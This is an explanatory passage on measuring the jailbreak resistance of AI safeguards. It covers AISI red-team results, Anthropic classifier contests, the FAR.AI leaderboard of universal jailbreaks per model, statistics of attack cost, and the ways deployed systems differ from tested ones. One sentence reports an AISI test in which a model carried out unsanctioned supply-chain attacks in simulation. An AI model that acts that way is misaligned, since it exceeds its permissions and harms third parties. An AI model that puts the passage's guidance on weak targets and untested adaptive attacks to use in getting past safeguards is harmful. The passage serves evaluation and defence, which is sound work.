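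Neither method yet covers free-form language. Smoothing, like Tramèr's theorem about detectors, needs a limit on how far an attacker can change an input, and jailbreak writers have no such limit. Narrower guarantees are possible. For example, a filter could check a message and every version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, and block the message if it flags any of them. An attacker couldn't hide a request that the filter would flag on its own by adding 20 or fewer tokens after it, but could still reword the request so that the filter doesn't flag it.

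Exact solution has two other problems. First, the game may have too many positions. Even ten machines would give about 469 million under the same rules, and a chatbot can receive far more messages than that. Second, exact solution requires an exact definition of the unsafe positions. Nobody has one for harmful answers, so testers use a judge model, and a proof would then guarantee only that the judge never flags an answer. No published guarantee appears to cover arbitrary rewording of requests to a large chatbot.

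### Measuring the effort that an attack takes

Testers of language models therefore mostly report how much effort an attack took, or how much effort they put in without finding one. Government testers have concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. It also reported that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

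Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives the underlying times as ten minutes and seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also reports that, in one case, breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer cannot expect safeguards to improve just because the model becomes more capable.

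If each of the two times comes from a single search, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of a search. If the two models were equally strong, there would still be a 1/43 chance, or about 2%, that the second took at least 42 times as long to break as the first. So the second model probably was harder to break, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600.

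*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team attacked another system, which the article does not name, with an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts. The six hours on hacking and the seven on biology are not directly comparable, because the experts may have used different tools and required different things of the answers.

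Anthropic's own tests of its classifiers involved far more hours. Participants in a paid contest spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Sharma and colleagues' first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, several hundred people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a public demonstration of a later version, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that their successor system withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing. The Decoder reports that no universal jailbreak was known when Fable 5 came out, although Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

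If successes arrive at a constant rate, T hours without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average as low as T/3 hours per success. That average is about 1,000 hours after 3,000 hours of testing, and about 570 after 1,700. The successor's figure is lower because people tested it for less time, so it isn't evidence that the successor is weaker. Both figures apply to attackers like the participants. Contest hours include time spent by beginners and by people who repeat each other's ideas, so 1,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer hours of work by an expert team with its own software.

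Queries are easier to count than hours, but a query count leaves out the attacker's thinking between queries. A monetary figure can combine computing and labour if the tester includes both. Each measure also depends on what the attacker has at the start, so a tester should report several measures.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

On July 29, 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks leading models by the cost of breaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

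The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Every combination was first tested on eight goals per area. Those that achieved at least half were then tested on 24 new goals, and those that again achieved at least half were tested on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it achieved at least 75% of the goals in one area.

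| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The difference between providers was so large that FAR.AI's scoring choices could hardly explain it. The expert's share of successful combinations was about 12 times the random share for Grok and 26 times for Gemini, even though the expert did not tailor the attacks to either model. However, nobody found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four. Grok 4.3, an earlier version, had ten, so its developer had evidently improved the biology safeguards while the others stayed about as weak or became weaker.

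The dollar figures are much less firm than the ranking. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, estimates of the cost of a jailbreak range from $24 to $954 against the same defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24, which appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding just one, correcting for near-duplicates, and get $206. That figure is for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and tests only the promising ones further. An attacker who tests every combination on 103 requests would spend $954.

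The announcement also says that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every area. But Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it worked in any one area, and they found no universal attack for biology.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out many undiscovered attacks. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true share of combinations that work could still be 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. The $14,000 figure comes from the same kind of calculation, so it partly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tried.

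Errors by the automated judge also made the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. On 600 responses checked by people, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to achieve about 98% of its goals to score 75%. The checkers rechecked only the responses where they had disagreed with the judge, which could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. The error rates probably vary between attacks, but a jailbreak that worked on 85% of requests could easily have gone uncounted.

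A more important limit is that the attacks were static. To limit cost, Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model and learn from its responses, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They tested only chat, without tools. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how useful they would be.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of these building blocks reliably gets harmful help in the five areas. FAR.AI recommends several layers of protection, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal state. The standard is a sensible use of a static test, because a model that fails has a weakness that other companies have already dealt with, and FAR.AI states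 that passing does not certify a model as secure.

### From the test to the deployed system

A deployed system can differ from the tested one in ways that make attacks easier or harder. Tools and permissions usually make them easier, or at least more damaging. A chat test like FAR.AI's therefore provides little evidence about an agent that can read e-mail and run code.

Some tests run a model with fewer protections than the deployed product has. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers simulated every action and turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. The model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, but the test did not measure how often such attacks would get past the product's classifiers.

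Attackers may have far more time than testers. A team with a week before a release can report that it found nothing in that time, but a popular model faces attackers for months. By the constant-rate calculation above, an attack that takes 1,000 hours to find on average would have a 63% chance of being found within 1,000 hours of work, and 1,000 people can do that much work in an hour.

Developers change their systems after testing. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the earlier security results and false refusal rate don't describe the updated system. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets the harmful answer from Opus 4.8 has still succeeded against the service, so a test should count the older model's replies.

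Monitoring and account bans can make the deployed system considerably safer than the test. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt gets the account closed. If attempts are independent, the chance of success before the ban is

p / (p + b(1 − p)).

With p = 1% and b = 10%, an account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is banned. The attacker therefore needs about 11 accounts on average, whereas a single account would be certain to succeed eventually if it could not be banned. Bans provide no benefit if new accounts are free or if the attacker can practise on a copy of the model.

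Attackers can also choose their target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try another. If several models could give equally useful help, an attacker would only have to pay to break the weakest, which would cost $58 in FAR.AI's tests, however good the other models' safeguards are. Strong safeguards still prevent misuse of the developer's own model, which matters most when that model can do things the others cannot.

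Knowledge of attacks also spreads, as it did after the Go experiments. Anyone could find some of the building blocks of FAR.AI's successful attacks on public forums in about 15 minutes. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work badly because developers block them, so they adapted the underlying ideas. The measured effort needed for an attack can therefore fall after publication, even if the system stays the same, and rise again when the developer responds.

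Finally, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that evidence from an assessment does not bound an adversary whose behaviour changes after the assessment ends.

### What a report has to state

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said that US government testers had called the updated safeguards "extraordinarily strong". On its own, this verdict is impossible to interpret, because it leaves out who attacked the system, for how long and what would have counted as a success. A usable report should state:

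- which of the three claims it makes, and for a guarantee, the exact set of attacks that the proof covers;
- the date and version of the whole system, including its filters, tools and any model that answers blocked requests;
- what the attackers wanted, knew and could do, and whether they could see the system's responses before trying again;
- the hours, queries and money spent, the attackers' experience and tools, and when and why they stopped;
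- what counted as a success, whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals, and how often the judge was wrong;
- how the same attacks did against the unprotected model, and what the defences cost in false refusals and unfinished tasks;
- which protections were missing from the test or present only in the test, such as account bans, and what has changed since.
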